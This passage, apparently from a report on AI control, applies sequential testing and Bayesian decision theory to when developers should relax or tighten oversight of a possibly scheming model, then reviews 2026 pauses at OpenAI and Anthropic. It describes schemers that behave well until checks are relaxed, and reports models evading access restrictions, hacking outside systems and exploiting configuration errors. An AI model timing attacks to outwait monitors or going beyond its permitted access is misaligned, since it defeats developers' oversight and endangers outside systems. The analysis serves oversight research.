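Statisticians have studied since the 1940s how long to keep gathering evidence before acting. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations as they arrive. The observer stops when the product crosses either of two limits and otherwise continues. If α is the acceptable chance of rejecting a benign model and β the acceptable chance of accepting a schemer, the limits are approximately

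upper limit = (1 − β)/α and lower limit = β/(1 − α).

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the developer rejects the model when the product reaches 95 and accepts it when the product falls to 0.051. With the strong check, the developer can reject the model after an alarm in any of the first four periods, or accept it after 14 clean periods in a row. With the weak check, which a schemer triggers in 1 per cent of periods, the developer needs 330 clean periods to accept the model. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Their proof assumes independent observations with known probabilities.

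Error rates chosen by convention may not suit the decision. Starting from *p* = 0.01, Wald's limits in this example correspond to posteriors of about 49 per cent and 0.05 per cent, but the developer in the running example should stop using the model at 33 per cent and could already use A at 0.6 per cent. A Bayesian version of the test solves this by deriving the limits from the losses due to mistakes and further observation. The optimal rule still has two limits, now stated as probabilities, and the developer keeps observing while *p* lies between them.

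Even this version fits a deployment only partly, since the model works while the developer watches and the protocol affects what they see. Decision theorists handle such cases with belief states. The developer doesn't know the true state, which is the model's type, but always knows their own probability for it, and can plan as though that probability were the state. If *n* periods remain, the highest total value they can expect is

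Vₙ(*p*) = max over protocols *m* of [EVₘ(*p*) + Σₒ Pr(*o* | *m*, *p*) Vₙ₋₁(*p*ₒ)],

where *o* is an observation the developer might make and *p*ₒ is the posterior after it. The first term in the brackets is the protocol's value now, which is all the one-period rule considers. The sum is the average value of the remaining periods, given what the protocol may reveal. In the two-period example, these terms are 0.22 and 0.67 for B, and 0.35 and 0.42 for C.

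The developer solves the equation backwards, starting with the last period. With one period left, there are no later choices for evidence to improve, so the switches come at 0.6, 7 and 33 per cent. The results for one period feed into the calculation for two, and so on. A fixed plan names a protocol for every possible history, and its expected value is a straight line in *p*. The best achievable value at each point is the highest of these lines, so the optimal rule divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and assigns one plan to each. Plans in different intervals can start with the same protocol and differ only in how they respond to an alarm.

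With several types of model, the belief state contains a probability for each type, and the calculation soon becomes too large to solve exactly. The more basic problem is that the equation assumes each type produces each observation with a fixed probability, but a schemer that understands the macro-protocol may change its behaviour in response.

### The schemer that waits

A rule that relaxes the checks after a clean record gives a schemer a reason to behave well at first. An attack has a 5 per cent chance of success under B and a 30 per cent chance under A, so a schemer that expects the developer to move from B to A does better by waiting.

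If every schemer waits to misbehave, a clean record leaves *p* at 0.01, where A is worth 0.64 and B is worth 0.74. A developer who moves from B to A then loses 0.10 in expected value, but may well believe that the record justified the move.

Now let a share *s* of the original probability of scheming belong to impatient schemers, which the checks would have caught by now, and the rest to schemers that wait. A clean record eliminates only the impatient ones, so it multiplies the odds by 1 − *s*, if false alarms are rare enough to ignore. The move to A pays when

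(1 − *s*) × 0.0101 < 0.006,

which requires *s* to be above about 0.41. Unless the developer believes that more than 41 per cent of the probability of scheming lay on schemers that would have shown themselves by now, they should stay with B. A more suspicious developer needs a larger share, 71 per cent with a prior of 0.02 and 89 per cent with a prior of 0.05.

The 41 per cent figure still understates the case for staying with B, because it counts attacks under B that waiting schemers don't make. If they would do nothing for as long as B lasts, they cause no harm, and the required share rises to about 51 per cent. But a schemer that realises the developer will never relax the checks has no reason to keep waiting, and might attack under B.

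How long a schemer will wait to attack depends on how likely it is to be replaced in the meantime. An attack is six times as likely to succeed under A as under B, so a schemer with a 5 per cent chance of being replaced in each period will wait up to 34 periods for the checks to be relaxed. With a 1 per cent chance, it will wait up to 178. If a macro-protocol requires a longer record than the schemer would wait for, waiting is no longer worthwhile and the record becomes informative again. But the developer doesn't know how patient a schemer would be, and each extra period under B reduces usefulness by 0.15 if the model is benign.

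The developer could instead never relax protection below that of B. This has the same effect as the cap of 0.05 on *h* and reduces usefulness by the same amount. A smaller step may be a better compromise, such as moving to the protocol considered earlier, with a usefulness of 0.90 and a harm probability of 0.15. At *p* = 0.01 its value is 0.741, almost the same as B's. If every schemer has waited, the developer loses only 0.001 by moving to it, compared with 0.10 by moving to A, and gains if some schemers would have shown themselves. If waiting schemers would never have attacked under B, the loss rises to 0.05, which is about a third of the loss from moving to A in that case.

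Returning to the safer protocol at random helps less than it appears to. If a schemer can tell which protocol is in force, it waits for the next period under A. If it can't, alternating at random between A and B makes its average probability of causing harm 0.175, and the mixture is worth 0.69 at *p* = 0.01, halfway between the values of A and B. The benefit comes from exposing attacks, because a schemer that attacks when it thinks the checks are weak will sometimes face B's full checks.

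The developer could use this more directly by making the checks appear weaker while keeping B in force. Suppose every waiting schemer attacks at the first apparent relaxation and B catches 90 per cent of them. If B catches nothing, *p* falls to about 0.1 per cent, which would justify moving to A. Like Chen and colleagues' tests, this fails if the schemer can tell a pretended relaxation from a real one, and a schemer that only suspects a trick will wait longer.

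The safest basis for relaxing the checks is therefore evidence that a schemer couldn't produce by waiting, such as a reliable examination of the model's internal reasoning. If the only new evidence is that the model behaved well under a rule that rewards good behaviour, the developer needs a separate argument that a schemer would have been too impatient or too clumsy to keep behaving well.

### How developers paused and resumed in 2026

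OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened restrictions on their models in 2026 and later relaxed some of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that works on its own for long periods. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, where the model did things that pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, it was told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for code. OpenAI paused access, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions and can interrupt it.

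OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged that everything they missed was low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It did not give a probability that the model was misaligned or a numerical threshold that the safeguards had to meet.

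The replay is limited evidence, mainly about the protocol. Twenty replays without a serious miss, for example, would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI also notes that replaying a session doesn't always reproduce the misbehaviour. The weeks without serious circumvention are evidence about the model only if a schemer would have tried something in that time. The original misconduct may also have been weak evidence of scheming; in another case, the model openly told the user that it was getting around a security check.

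A developer can reasonably resume after an alarm even if *p* hasn't fallen. In the running example, the alarm with a ratio of 10 raised *p* to 9 per cent and made C the best protocol. If the developer then improves B's checks enough to cut its harm probability from 0.05 to below 0.04 without reducing its usefulness, B becomes the best protocol again at the same *p*. If the new checks interrupt more legitimate work, the harm probability has to fall further. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

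After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer to gather "more evidence of alignment". The August statement describing these decisions also contains the closest thing to an explicit switching rule. When the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

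This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which makes sense when pausing does little harm and can be reversed. If the only options in the running example are A and D, the developer should stop once the probability of scheming, *p*, reaches about 3 per cent. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises *p* from 1 to 9 per cent, so it justifies stopping even though the model is probably benign.

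OpenAI's other explicit threshold concerned capability. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Greater capability affects the size and likelihood of the harm a schemer could do more than it affects the probability that the model is a schemer. It can still change which protocol a developer should use. If *L* rises from 100 to 1,000 in the running example, a developer at *p* = 0.01 should move from B to C even if it has seen no alarms.

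OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It also reports that, in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. That result could considerably lower the estimated risk of rule-breaking, but it lowers *p* much less if a schemer might have recognised the test.

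Another pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the restricted environments and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An outsider estimating *h* therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own account for part of the improvement.

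Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes how the company paused some work after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, then resumed it in stages. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of test were running again and most training had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review, and others pending an improved automatic detector. Each kind of work could restart when its own safeguards were ready, rather than in a single switch between protocols.

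For internal tests, Anthropic cited a search of recent records that found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own restricted environments to reach outside systems, though models had made use of several configuration errors. For outside testers, it relied on new rules, including checks of the environment before each test and monitoring during it. Like OpenAI, it gave no probability of misalignment and no numerical threshold for resuming. Its "exit criteria" governed when staff moved to security work could return to their usual jobs.

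Anthropic had already been through a similar process in the spring, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, and required every repaired one to pass a new review before use. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the monitors' warnings as false positives. A macro-protocol that ignores dismissed alarms can miss real warnings in the same way. Suppose an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 10, and reviewers dismiss 95 per cent of false alarms but also half of the real ones. A dismissed alarm still has a ratio of 10 × 0.50/0.95, or about 5.3, and should raise *p* from 1 to 5 per cent.

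The incidents also showed that a clean record before release can be a poor predictor of later behavior. In its assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The tests may simply not have included the conditions that led to the misconduct, so the models needn't have been waiting for an opportunity. In either case, a developer who had relaxed the checks because of those audits would have relied on them too much.

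OpenAI later made its procedure more formal. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it described full safety cases as a long-term aim. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to outside users. The company relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment, and widens access later. A macro-protocol would follow the same order as *p* falls, but OpenAI's standard for slowing or stopping remained qualitative. In September, it had promised to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk".

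Without a stated probability or loss, an outsider can't tell whether the developer resumed because it trusts the model more, trusts the safeguards more, or decided that the delay was unacceptable. Publishing *p* and *h* separately before and after each pause would let outsiders tell the first two reasons apart.
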